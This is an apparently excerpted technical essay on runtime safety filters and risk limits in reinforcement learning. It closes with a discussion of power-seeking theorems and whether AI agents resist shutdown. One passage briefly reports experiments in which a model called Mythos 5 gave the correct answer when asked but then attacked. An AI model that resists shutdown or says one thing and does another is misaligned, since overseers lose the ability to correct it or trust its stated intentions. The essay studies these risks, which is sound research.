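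A simulated backup must also end in a state from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise, a policy that avoids collisions for 100 steps could still cause one at step 101. For a car in an empty arena, standing still is enough. An aircraft would need something like a circular path clear of the terrain, and simulating only a few seconds of flight cannot confirm that it will reach one.

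### When the assumptions fail

A filter's guarantee holds only for environments that match its model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build a shield, the shield's side wins if the environment does something the model rules out. If the water tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres a second, the shield can follow its rules while the tank runs dry. A filter designed for good brakes will let the car come within 25 m of the wall at 20 m/s. If worn brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the wall at about 14 m/s, even though the filter intervened when its model required.

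Pranger and Könighofer consider building the model the main remaining obstacle to using shields. The user must also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model, and a mistake there makes the shield check the wrong state. If an unexpected event pushes the agent into a state where no action is safe enough, their shield falls back on the least risky actions. This may prevent some accidents, but it can't restore the safety guarantee.

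Poor knowledge of the state can cause the same problems as a wrong model, as it did for Paudel and Borquez's simulated drone. A filter that allowed cautiously for the uncertainty prevented the drone's collisions, but caution isn't always enough if the filter's test for safe actions is poor.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per run on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, each drone could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. When satellite positioning was accurate, a learned policy kept the drones apart almost perfectly, with 0.02 near-collisions (two drones within 100 m of each other) per run. Zongo and Wei then let an adversary distort the reported positions and speeds so that dangerous encounters looked harmless. At the highest level of distortion, near-collisions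 rose to 0.67 per run.

They compared two remedies. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the distorted data. An action filter then predicted a safety score one second ahead, based on distance and closing speed, and overrode the policy if the score would fall too fast. An observation filter did not override the policy's actions, but gave it the worst-case situation instead of the reported one.

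The action filter made no measurable difference. At its most pessimistic setting, when the distortion was mild, it overrode nearly every decision and still didn't reduce near-collisions. Increasing the weight on closing speed made the results worse. Zongo and Wei say in one place that filtered drones did worse than unfiltered ones at the highest weight, and in another that the two did about equally badly. The observation filter cut near-collisions by 90% on average across the levels of distortion, from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, but raised them from 0.02 to 0.08 when positioning was accurate.

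This doesn't contradict the classical theorem, because the action filter never used a viability kernel. Zongo and Wei designed its scoring formula by hand, and its prediction assumed that the other drone would hold its speed. The filter almost always found an action that satisfied its condition, but near-collisions were about as common as without it, so satisfying the condition evidently didn't keep the drones safe. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the filter looking only one second ahead, so that it kept interrupting manoeuvres the policy had learned to carry out over many seconds. That is plausible, but they didn't test a filter with a longer horizon.

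Zongo and Wei point out that the observation filter relies on the policy for safety and guarantees none itself. It worked because this policy had learned to keep its distance from traffic that appeared close in its observations. Correcting the positions of other drones would have no effect on a policy that did not respond to them.

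## When some risk of failure is accepted

In wind or traffic, almost any action carries some risk, so a zero-risk filter may leave a machine few actions to choose from. Designers can instead choose a limit ν and require only that the failure probability from the starting state be at most ν. But when ν is above zero, the current state no longer determines which actions a filter can allow, even when combined with the complete history.

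### The lowest and highest failure probability

Heck and colleagues describe each state s by two numbers:

V_min(s) = min over all policies π of p(s, π)

V_max(s) = max over all policies π of p(s, π)

V_min and V_max are probabilities, unlike the safety margin V used earlier. V_min is 0 if and only if the state is in the viability kernel, and V_max is 0 if and only if the state is in the invariance kernel. Neither depends on how the agent will act.

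The three definitions of a safe state extend easily to a risk limit ν. A state can be safe for some policy (V_min(s) ≤ ν), for every policy (V_max(s) ≤ ν) or for the agent's policy (p(s, π) ≤ ν). The limit is harder to enforce with a filter. At zero risk, the filter only has to keep the agent in the kernel. The obvious counterpart would be to keep the agent in states where V_min(s) ≤ ν.

Suppose a robot can stop safely at any time, but at every step it takes a shortcut with a 1% risk of failure, and the limit on that risk is 10%. As long as the robot survives, V_min is 0 and each shortcut alone is well within the limit, so the filter allows all of them. After 100 shortcuts, the probability that the robot has failed is 63%.

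### Risk that adds up along a path

Some practical filters have this defect. A δ-shield blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable failure probability by more than a set factor or amount, but it doesn't track the total increase over successive actions. Heck and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can choose a risk-free action or one with a 10% risk of failure. In the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The agent's overall probability of failure is 10% if it never chooses the risky action, 19% if it chooses it once, and 27.1% if it chooses it twice.

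With a limit of 20%, the risky action in the second stage is acceptable only if the agent chose the plain action in the first. A filter can handle this by recording the agent's past actions, which in effect adds them to the state, as the water tank's shield did with the time since the valve last moved. Such a record is not always enough, however, so accepting some risk can do more than make the state larger.

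### A fork with no right answer

Heck and colleagues prove that remembering is not enough, using a decision process with five states. The states can be pictured as a fork in a road, its two branches, a safe end and a crash. A fair coin sends a vehicle left or right at the fork, and on either branch it can stop and reach the safe end or drive on and crash. The limit on the risk of a crash is 50%.

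| On the left | On the right | Failure probability from the fork | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| drive on | stop | 50% | yes |
| stop | drive on | 50% | yes |
| drive on | drive on | 100% | no |

Suppose a filter is both safe, so that every policy run through it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive, so that it never changes a policy that already does. Now give it the vehicle that would drive on in both branches. The coin sends this vehicle left, and it proposes to drive on. The filter has two options:

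- It can block the proposal. But a vehicle that drives on only on the left would have made the same proposal after the same history, and that vehicle is within the limit. The filter is then not maximally permissive.
- It can allow the proposal. To be safe, it must then block driving on when the coin comes up right. But that also blocks the vehicle that drives on only on the right, which is within the limit too.

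Neither option works, so no such filter exists. The same argument applies to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 5%, suppose the vehicle crashes before the fork 2.5% of the time, reaches the fork 5% of the time, and otherwise ends up safe. It then meets the limit exactly when its failure probability at the fork is at most 50%.

The reason lies in how the failure probability at the fork combines the two branches:

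p(fork) = ½ p(left) + ½ p(right)

An average of two probabilities is zero only if both are zero. If no risk is accepted, a filter can therefore evaluate each branch separately, which is why it can be both safe and maximally permissive. If the average may be as high as 50%, the acceptable risk on the left branch depends on how much risk the vehicle would take on the right.

On the left branch, the filter can have complete information about the vehicle, the road and everything that has happened so far, but it still cannot determine what the vehicle would have done on the right. A filter with access to the whole policy in advance could calculate the failure probability and intervene only if it exceeded the limit. But its assessment of an action would then depend on the agent's policy, and would have to be redone when the policy changed.

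### Filters that give up one guarantee

Heck and colleagues build two filters that each preserve one of the guarantees and weaken the other. Both keep a running total along the agent's path. Let Pr(k) be the probability of the history up to step k, given the agent's choices, and let d_k be the agent's choice, possibly a random mixture of actions, in state s_k. Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) are the lowest and highest failure probabilities still achievable after choice d in state s.

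Incurred risk = Σ_k Pr(k) [Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)]

Incurred safety = Σ_k Pr(k) [V_max(s_k) − Q_max(s_k, d_k)]

The optimistic filter assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible on every branch it hasn't visited. It allows a choice as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions. It never interferes with a policy that stays within the limit, but it can let through policies that exceed it.

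The pessimistic filter assumes the agent would behave as unsafely as possible on the branches it did not visit. It allows a risky choice only if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν, which means the agent has been careful enough so far to stay within the limit even then. Every policy run through this filter is safe, but the filter also blocks many policies that were already safe.

In the three-stage example, an agent that doesn't choose at random stays within the 20% limit under either filter. The optimistic filter allows the first risky action, which uses 9 of the 10 percentage points in its risk budget, and then blocks the second. The pessimistic filter blocks the first and allows the second. At the fork, the optimistic filter allows a vehicle to drive on in both branches, although it is then certain to crash. Driving on adds ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5 to the incurred risk in either branch,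 which exactly meets the filter's limit. The pessimistic filter requires an incurred safety of 0.5, and a vehicle that proposes to drive on has incurred none, so the filter always makes it stop.

Saturated filters lie between the two. A filter is saturated if it is safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. At the fork, one saturated filter lets the vehicle keep driving only on the left, and another only on the right. More generally, a filter can let the vehicle keep driving with probability up to q on the left and up to 1 − q on the right, and each value of q gives a different saturated filter. Heck and colleagues prove that every decision process has at least one saturated filter for any limit.

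The decision process and the limit don't determine which saturated filter to use, so someone has to decide where the agent may take its risks. At zero risk the kernel is unique, so no such decision is needed.

### Building a filter from a log

The existence proof doesn't show how to find a saturated filter, so Heck and colleagues approximate one. Their offline filter starts by allowing only the safest actions, then works through a log of an agent's past choices. For each choice, it calculates the highest failure probability that any policy could reach if the filter also allowed that choice. If the result is within the limit, the filter permanently allows the choice. At the fork, it therefore lets the agent drive on in whichever branch comes first in the log, and never in the other.

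The online filter needs no log. It blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up and decides after the episode whether to allow it in future. If it granted permissions during an episode, it would let the vehicle drive on if the coin came up left, since no other permission existed yet, and would do the same if the coin came up right. The vehicle would then be certain to crash, even though each permission was acceptable when the filter granted it. The filter must therefore settle its permissions before the coin is tossed.

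Both filters were tested on four small simulations: a slippery corridor with a pit, two delivery drones on grids of different sizes, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. Each simulation had a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one and one that acted at random. For the greedy agent on the smaller drone grid, with a limit of 20%, the results over the first 50 steps were as follows:

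| Filter | Failure probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Zero-risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| Optimistic | about 24% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Offline, without memory | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield and the optimistic filter blocked nothing and exceeded the risk limit. The pessimistic filter was as restrictive as the zero-risk one. The offline filter used all the risk the limit allowed and permitted three times as many actions as the zero-risk filter. A version that ignored the history gained very little over the zero-risk filter, so keeping the history was worthwhile in this case.

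With smaller limits, the offline filter allowed far fewer of the greedy agent's actions, 25.9% at a limit of 5% and 21.8% at 1%. It also did worse than the additive δ-shield on the larger drone grid, where the unfiltered greedy agent failed 91.2% of the time. There the δ-shield allowed 91.5% of actions with a failure probability of 13.9%, while the offline filter allowed 74.3% with a failure probability of 20%. The δ-shield happened to suit that grid, but it isn't guaranteed to suit others.

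The timid agent's results on the smaller grid show the theorem's drawback. Without a filter, this agent failed only 1.4% of the time, far below the 20% limit, yet the offline filter blocked about 15% of its actions.

The offline filter in these tests had learned from a million steps taken by the agent it later supervised. It would keep any other agent within the limit too, whatever its policy, but it would be less useful to an agent with different habits. It would restrict such an agent to the safest actions more often, because its permissions cover situations that the original agent tends to get into.

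### Limits on expected cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning sets a more general kind of limit, using constrained Markov decision processes, in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) defines the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost C(π) is at most a threshold d. Later costs may count for less. If the only cost is 1 for entering the failure set, regardless of when, then C(π) is the failure probability from the starting state and d is ν.

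A constraint like this applies to a whole policy from a given start. It doesn't classify individual states or actions, and using it that way can rule out the best policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.5, in which the best permitted policy chooses each of two actions with probability 0.5, giving an expected cost of 0.5. A zero-risk filter would block the costly action. So would a rule that no single run may cost more than 0.5, because some runs with that action do.

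The constraint can also lead to odd choices partway through. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time, on average, in bad states. It first moves, with equal probability, to region 1, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does, or to a state y. At y it can choose region 2, which pays $10 per step, or region 3, which pays $20 per step and where it spends 10% of its time in bad states.

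If the agent plans to choose region 3, its average is (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, which is over the limit. So it has to choose region 2, where it spends no more than 5% of its time in bad states. An agent that had started at y could choose region 3, since 10% is under the limit. Both agents are in the same state, with the same options and possible futures, but one of them could have ended up in region 1 earlier, which can no longer happen.

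Chong and colleagues describe this as a change in the constraint. When the agent reaches y, the possibility of region 1 has already used up part of the allowance, so the limit from there is 5%. The allowance can also grow. In another of their examples, a person wants to be broke no more than 30% of the time on average, and will probably be broke 20% of the time. If this person wins a lottery with a 1% chance of winning, even being broke forever afterwards would raise the average only to 20.8%. The best policy within the limit is therefore to squander the winnings, because a limit on the average gives almost no protection in rare situations.

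Haviv proposed applying the limit to every possible run instead of the average. In his example that leaves no acceptable policy, because the agent may land in region 1 and can do nothing about it there. Chong and colleagues suggest applying limits only to what a decision can still affect. At y, the agent would then ignore region 1 and choose region 3. The verdict again depends only on the present state, but the overall average is 15%, so the designer has to give up the original limit.

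*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* rejects expected-cost limits for safety-critical systems because they permit rare catastrophic failures in individual runs. Limiting the average is sensible for recurring problems such as wear or delay. For crashes, the objection is sound if the risk can be reduced to zero, but that isn't possible on many real machines.

### Carrying the risk budget in the state

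If the missing information is how the agent divides its risk among the branches, the agent can be made to declare it. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pair each state s with a budget q, the highest failure probability still permitted from there. The agent starts with a budget of ν. At each step it chooses an action, or a mixture of actions, and also announces a budget α(s′) for every possible next state. The filter enforces two conditions:

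- The announced budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, add up to no more than q.
- No next state gets a budget below V_min(s′), since the agent could not keep to it.

At the fork, the vehicle has a budget of 0.5 and must announce budgets for the two branches that average no more than 0.5. If it announces 1 for the left and 0 for the right, it may drive on when the coin comes up left and must stop otherwise. If it announces 0.5 for each, it may drive on half the time in either branch. It cannot announce 1 for both. The vehicle can follow any of the three policies within the limit by announcing the right budgets.

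Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this enlarged process that depends only on the current state and budget keeps the failure probability at or below ν. They also prove that, if V_min is exact, the best such policy earns as much as the best safe policy of the original process. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers filters that receive only the agent's choices along one path. Here the agent also makes commitments about the other branches before chance selects one.

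Including the budget makes the state sufficient again, but unlike most parts of a state, the budget can't be measured by inspecting the vehicle and its surroundings. Two vehicles on the left branch can have the same position, speed and surroundings, yet one is allowed to drive on and the other is not, because of what each announced earlier about its future policy.

Earlier work used simpler budgets. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space (2019)*, the policy also chooses its next budget, but that budget is the same whichever state comes next. The vehicle at the fork would have to carry a budget of 0.5 into both branches, even if the risk were worth taking only on the left. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL (2020)* shows that when an agent must stop once its actual costs exceed a budget, the right action in a state can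 depend on how much of the budget is left. Counting actual costs works for fuel or money but not for crashes, because the count stays at zero until a crash has happened, so a budget for crashes has to count probabilities.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on small games and a data-buffering task, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states in its safety model. The agents stayed within the limits throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with two standard methods for expected-cost constraints. Learning was slowest in a task where the direct route to the goal was too dangerous and the agent had to find a way around lava.

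The method needs a model of everything that affects safety, and a careful estimate of V_min. The usual way of calculating V_min starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early gives a number that is too low and a filter that is too lenient. The researchers therefore use algorithms that approach V_min from above. *ProSh* needs no model because it learns an estimate of the lowest achievable cost, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. The proof that it preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

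### When no state is safe forever

Some machines face a small risk at every moment, whatever they do. If a drone has at least a 0.1% chance of crashing in every hour of operation, its chance of surviving 1,000 hours is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. V_min is therefore 1 in every state, the viability kernel is empty, and no policy can meet a limit below 100%. These definitions then can't distinguish the safety of a drone hovering in calm air from that of one about to hit a tree.

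A designer can limit the failure probability for a fixed period instead, but must then choose the period and include the remaining time in the state. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EigenSafe*, look at how fast the probability of survival declines. Let Z(t, s) be the probability that an agent starting in s has not failed after t steps under policy π. For large t, it approaches

Z(t, s) ≈ c · φ(s) · ρᵗ

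where c is a constant. The number ρ is the policy's long-run survival rate per step, and it is the same for every starting state. The function φ shows how much better or worse it is to start in one state than in another. Together they are the dominant eigenpair of the policy, the solution with the largest ρ to the equation

ρ φ(s) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′|s) φ(s′)

where P_π(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under π, and φ is zero in the failure set.

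Take the five-state vehicle without its Dock. On the Ledge it tries to go back, but 10% of the time it slips onto the Slide. A bold vehicle goes forward from the Road half the time and otherwise stays there. Its equations are

ρ φ(Road) = 0.5 φ(Road) + 0.5 φ(Ledge)

ρ φ(Ledge) = 0.9 φ(Road)

With φ(Road) set to 1, the solution is ρ ≈ 0.966 and φ(Ledge) ≈ 0.93. φ(Slide) is 0 because a vehicle there always crashes on the next step. A cautious vehicle that goes forward only one time in ten has ρ ≈ 0.991. Starting from the Road, both vehicles eventually crash with probability 1, but the cautious one has about a 40% chance of surviving 100 steps, and the bold one about 3%.

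The approximation requires that the agent can get from any non-failed state to any other before it fails. Jang and colleagues consider this realistic for most robots. This condition would not hold in Haviv's example, where the agent enters a region and never leaves, so a single rate could not describe all the regions.

Survival rates can rank states only for a given policy. Long-run survival from the Ledge is 7% less likely than from the Road for the bold vehicle, and 9% less likely for the cautious one. To use the method in training, a designer can require ρ to be at least some target very close to 1, since even at ρ = 0.9 the robot will probably fail within a few dozen steps. Jang and colleagues trained simulated robots this way on four tasks, including running while balancing a ball, and report that the method balanced reward and survival better than three others.

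They also used the method to filter the actions of a real robot arm, which had to pour a bowl of almonds into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. From 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations, they trained a network to estimate φ for pairs of states and actions. At each step, a separately trained policy proposed 50 actions, and the filter picked one by its rank. Choosing the tenth-best action worked better than using either the unfiltered policy or a policy trained only on the successes. Choosing the top-rated action worked less well, probably because the network often gave its top ratings to unusual actions on which it had little data.

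With 20 trials per setting, small differences between the settings could be due to chance. The ratings describe how likely an action was to end well if followed by the behaviour in the demonstrations, more than half of which failed. Once the filter was on, the arm followed a different policy, and nobody had calculated the survival rate for that policy.

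## Worst case, average and margin over possible future policies

A manufacturer may have to decide whether the Road is safe before it has trained the software that will drive the vehicle. It can't calculate p(s, π), because it doesn't know the policy π. But it may know which policies the vehicle could end up with, and can then judge the Road by that policy class, written Π.

### The worst case over a class

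The worst case is the highest failure probability of any policy in the class:

max over π in Π of p(s, π)

If this is zero, the state is safe whichever of these policies the vehicle gets. Every policy in the set has to be safe because a training run determines which one the vehicle gets. In the discussion of securitism, one safe policy was enough because the agent picked its own.

The safe set then depends on what the manufacturer can guarantee about the software:

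| Guarantee | States that are safe for the whole class |
|---|---|
| None | Dock |
| The vehicle never drives forward on the Road | Dock, Road |
| The vehicle always goes back from the Ledge | Dock, Road, Ledge |

The first set is the invariance kernel and the last is the viability kernel. The safe set for any class of policies lies between these two, and adding policies to the class can only remove states from its safe set.

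The worst case requires no forecast of which policy training will produce. It is suitable when a single failure would be intolerable and the class of policies is small, such as three finished controllers from which an operator will choose one. But one unsafe policy disqualifies a state, so a large class may leave no safe states, as happened when the five-state vehicle gained a way to roll out of the Dock.

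### The average over a class

The average needs a probability distribution μ on the class, where μ(π) is the chance that the agent ends up with policy π:

Σ_π μ(π) p(s, π)

The average risk over policies is zero only if every policy with a positive weight is safe, so requiring zero average risk is as strict as requiring safety in the worst case over those policies. The average becomes useful when designers accept some risk or want to rank states that are neither safe under every policy nor lost under all of them.

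Suppose the five-state vehicle picks one of its available actions at random at every step, each with the same probability. Its failure probabilities satisfy

p(Road) = ⅓ · 0 + ⅓ p(Road) + ⅓ p(Ledge)

p(Ledge) = ½ p(Road) + ½ · 1

The first equation gives p(Road) = ½ p(Ledge), and the second then gives p(Ledge) = 2/3 and p(Road) = 1/3. From either state, the best policy has a failure probability of 0 and the worst has a failure probability of 1, so the two states differ in their average but not in their extremes.

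"At random" can also mean something else. If the vehicle draws one of its six fixed policies at the start and keeps to it, only one of the six crashes from the Road and three crash from the Ledge:

| State | Best policy | Average of six fixed policies | Random choice at each step | Worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ledge | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
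| Slide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both averages weight all options equally, but the risk on the Road is twice as high under one as under the other. A designer who accepts a 20% risk would therefore let the vehicle onto the Road under only one of them, and no fact about the vehicle determines which average is right.

An average also gives little information about how failures cluster. If a fixed policy is drawn separately for each of 600 vehicles on the Road, about 100 of them will crash. If the manufacturer instead draws one policy for software that all 600 run, the average is still 1/6, but there is a one-in-six chance that all 600 crash.

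### When training selects the policy

Now the Slide has a parcel on it, and the vehicle earns a reward of 1 for reaching it, with no extra penalty for crashing. The road, the available actions and both averages are unchanged, but a vehicle trained to earn this reward will drive forward at every opportunity, so its failure probability from the Road is 1.

Even weak selection produces this effect. Suppose the developers draw ten of the fixed policies at random, with repeats allowed, try each from the Road, and keep one that reaches the parcel if any does. Each draw has a 1/6 chance of picking a policy that reaches the parcel. The chance that at least one of the ten does, so that the developers keep a policy that crashes, is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%. With twenty draws it is 97%.

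Selection can also make the average too pessimistic. If the penalty for a crash is much larger than the reward for the parcel, training favours vehicles that turn back, and their risk from the Road is close to zero. The average of 1/3 is wrong in both cases because it leaves out the reward. It would be wrong for the same reason if an agent rewrote its own policy to get more reward.

### Averaging over goals

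One way to bring rewards in is to average over them. For each possible reward function, one works out what an agent that maximizes it would do, and then counts how many reward functions lead to a given behaviour. The power-seeking theorems take this approach, and some researchers cite them as evidence that advanced AI systems will tend to resist shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known of these theorems in 2021. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it, the power of a state s is

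Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions R, V*(s) is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor. Power thus measures how well an agent with a randomly drawn goal could do from s, excluding the reward for being in s itself.

The theorems compare states by relabelling. Suppose that every option an agent has after one move has a counterpart among its options after a second. Then, across all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour the second move as favour the first.

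Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down, which is a single state it never leaves, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. If the room had nine states, the agent would avoid shutdown in nine out of ten assignments.

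Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such counts ignore the designers. We need to know how agents will behave given the rewards people choose for them, whereas the theorems describe what would happen if nobody exercised any judgement in choosing. Choosing good rewards may be hard, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 18 states and the room has two, the agent goes to Dreamland under 90% of the reward orders. Either most agents would go there, which would give developers an easy remedy for shutdown resistance, or a sophisticated agent would see that the 18 states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad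 finds the second possibility plausible, but if it is right, the number of states poorly predicts what an agent will want.

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that we learn little about what an agent will do with its actual values from what it would do if those values were shuffled. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling a decent person's values over these four outcomes favour a crime, but that hardly makes a decent person more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects capable AI systems to be similar, because they learn about morality from their training data. He told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours for research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

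That example is weak evidence about behaviour, because in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments Mythos 5 also gave the right answer when asked, but then attacked. But the wide differences in attack rates between models in those experiments support Thorstad's main point, since counting possible reward functions would not have predicted any of them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. His agent has a randomly drawn utility function, which scores each possible outcome. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no range of scores, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent to everything. He proves that if one option leaves open every prospect that a second does, plus some further ones, the agent is more likely to choose the first option. It can still achieve anything the smaller set of prospects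 allowed, and for some goals the additional prospects are better. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the first option.

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely have this form, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. He also proves that no ranking of all choices by power can predict what such an agent will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can either rule out one and get each of the others with probability 1/3, or raise one to a probability of 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6. An agent that is content with any outcome except one should rule that one out, which raises its chance of success from 83% to 100%. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose to make it more likely, which gives a 50% chance of success instead of 33%. A distribution can satisfy all of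 Tarsney's conditions and give either kind of agent a probability close to 1, so the conditions don't settle which choice is more likely.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who has himself averaged over an artificial agent's possible desires, challenged critics in an online discussion to say which distribution they would use instead. The challenge is fair to anyone who still claims that power-seeking is likely and disputes only the calculation. Thorstad can decline it, since he argues that such claims need evidence about how developers train their systems.

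Tarsney observes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, though he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. A rough average might be enough to justify precautions, but not to call a state safe, which requires confidence that training won't select a dangerous policy included in the average.

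### Counting viable actions

Another approach measures how much room for error a state leaves, without forecasting the policy. Heim and colleagues define a safety measure Λ(s) as the number of viable actions in state s, or the size of the set of viable actions if actions are continuous. In their spaceship example, Λ is 1 in the lowest viable state and 0 in the state below it. Like the kernel, Λ stays the same when developers retrain the agent.

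For the five-state vehicle, Λ is 3 on the Road, 1 on the Ledge, 1 in the Dock and 0 on the Slide. Nothing can go wrong in the Dock, but it gets the same value as the Ledge because it offers only one action. The share of viable actions distinguishes the two, at 100% for the Dock and 50% for the Ledge. In Heim and colleagues' set-up, every state offers the same actions, so the number and share of viable actions rank states identically.

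Heim and colleagues suggest keeping the agent in states where Λ is above some chosen level, as a reserve against disturbances. They hold that an agent in such a state can stay above that level indefinitely, but this doesn't follow from the definition. A robot might have three viable actions in a corridor, all of which lead onto a beam where only one action is viable. To find the states from which an agent can keep its reserve, one can treat every state where Λ is too low as a failure and run the deletion procedure again.

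Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Viability of Future Actions* with a small example. An agent can reach its destination through either of two states, one of which offers an extra viable action that leads to a state with few options. Summing Λ along each route counts that action in the state's favour, so the two routes score equally, although an agent that sometimes slips would be better off on the route without that action.

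### Rewarding an agent for keeping options open

Massiani and colleagues therefore measure the options that a policy actually uses. The entropy of a policy in state s is −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s). It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and ln k if it picks among k actions with equal probability. A policy that takes only viable actions has an entropy of at most ln Λ(s), so its entropy can't be high in a state where most actions are fatal.

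Entropy regularization, a common technique in reinforcement learning, adds this quantity to the reward at each step, multiplied by a factor α called the temperature. Researchers introduced it mainly to make agents explore. Massiani and colleagues argue that, when failure is forbidden or penalized, it also makes agents avoid danger, because an agent accumulates more entropy over time in states where many actions remain viable.

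In their first experiment, an agent crosses a small grid with a cliff of three squares in the bottom row. At low temperatures its most likely route runs close to the cliff, and at higher temperatures that route is longer and further away. If the agent maximizes entropy alone and starts on the left, it heads for the top left corner and doesn't cross.

Their second experiment resembles the vehicle with the parcel. The agent balances a pendulum upright and earns more the closer the pendulum leans to 40 degrees from vertical. Its motor is too weak to hold the pendulum there, so the target is outside the viability kernel, and a pendulum that leans too far will fall past 90 degrees, which counts as failure and carries a penalty. The agent trained without disturbances. In the tests, Massiani and colleagues added random errors to its actions, which range from −2 to 2. These are the shares of runs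 without a failure, averaged over 25 trained agents per temperature:

| Largest error | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8 | 0% | 67% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 42% | 66% |

All the agents leaned towards the target and were safe when there were no errors. At higher temperatures they leaned less far, so they earned less reward and had more room for error.

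The results for a simulated hopping robot were less regular. With errors of up to half the maximum action, it avoided failure in 31% of runs at a temperature of 0.1 and in 92% at 0.8. At 1.0, it failed in 11% of runs even without errors. At high temperatures, some robots learned to stand still instead of hopping forward.

Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty for failure pushes the probability of every non-viable action in the kernel below any chosen limit. The probability can't reach zero, because an agent with this objective gives every action some chance. In use, the agent can always take its most likely action, and with a large enough penalty this policy is safe starting from any state in the kernel. Higher temperatures require larger penalties. The proof covers an agent whose actions have no errors, so the resistance to errors is an experimental finding.

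Entropy also depends on how one counts actions. In the five-state example with a discount factor of 0.9, a vehicle that maximizes entropy while taking only viable actions goes from the Road to the Dock less than 1% of the time, because the Dock offers no choice. If the Dock has three buttons that all do nothing, the vehicle goes there 52% of the time, even though the Dock is exactly as safe as before. The agents in the grid experiment have similarly idle choices at their target, where all four actions leave them in place.

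### Policies that nearly maximize a known reward

If the developers know the reward and expect training to work well, they can narrow the class to policies whose value is close to the best achievable. In the earlier example of the vehicle and the parcel, with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy from the Road reaches the parcel on its second move and has a value of 0.9. A vehicle that crashes with probability p gets the parcel with the same probability, so its value is at most 0.9p. If its value is within 0.1 of the best, p must be more than 8/9. If the reward is instead for driving into the Dock, the best value from the Road is 1 and a vehicle that crashes with probability p has a value of at most 1 − p, so being within 0.1 of the best requires p to be less than 1/10.

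If the agent can follow any policy, the probability of failure from the Road can be anything from 0 to 1. Knowing the reward narrows this range to between 8/9 and 1 in one case and between 0 and 1/10 in the other, even if the exact policy is unknown.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, use such a class to study whether an agent reaches shutdown states, rather than whether it avoids them. Once the agent has shut down, it stays shut down. They call a decision process (N, ε)-safe if every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, from any starting state. This definition takes the worst case over the near-optimal policies.

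They then ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in a slightly different environment. To make "slightly different" precise, they use a bisimulation metric, which treats two states as close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar states:

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) }

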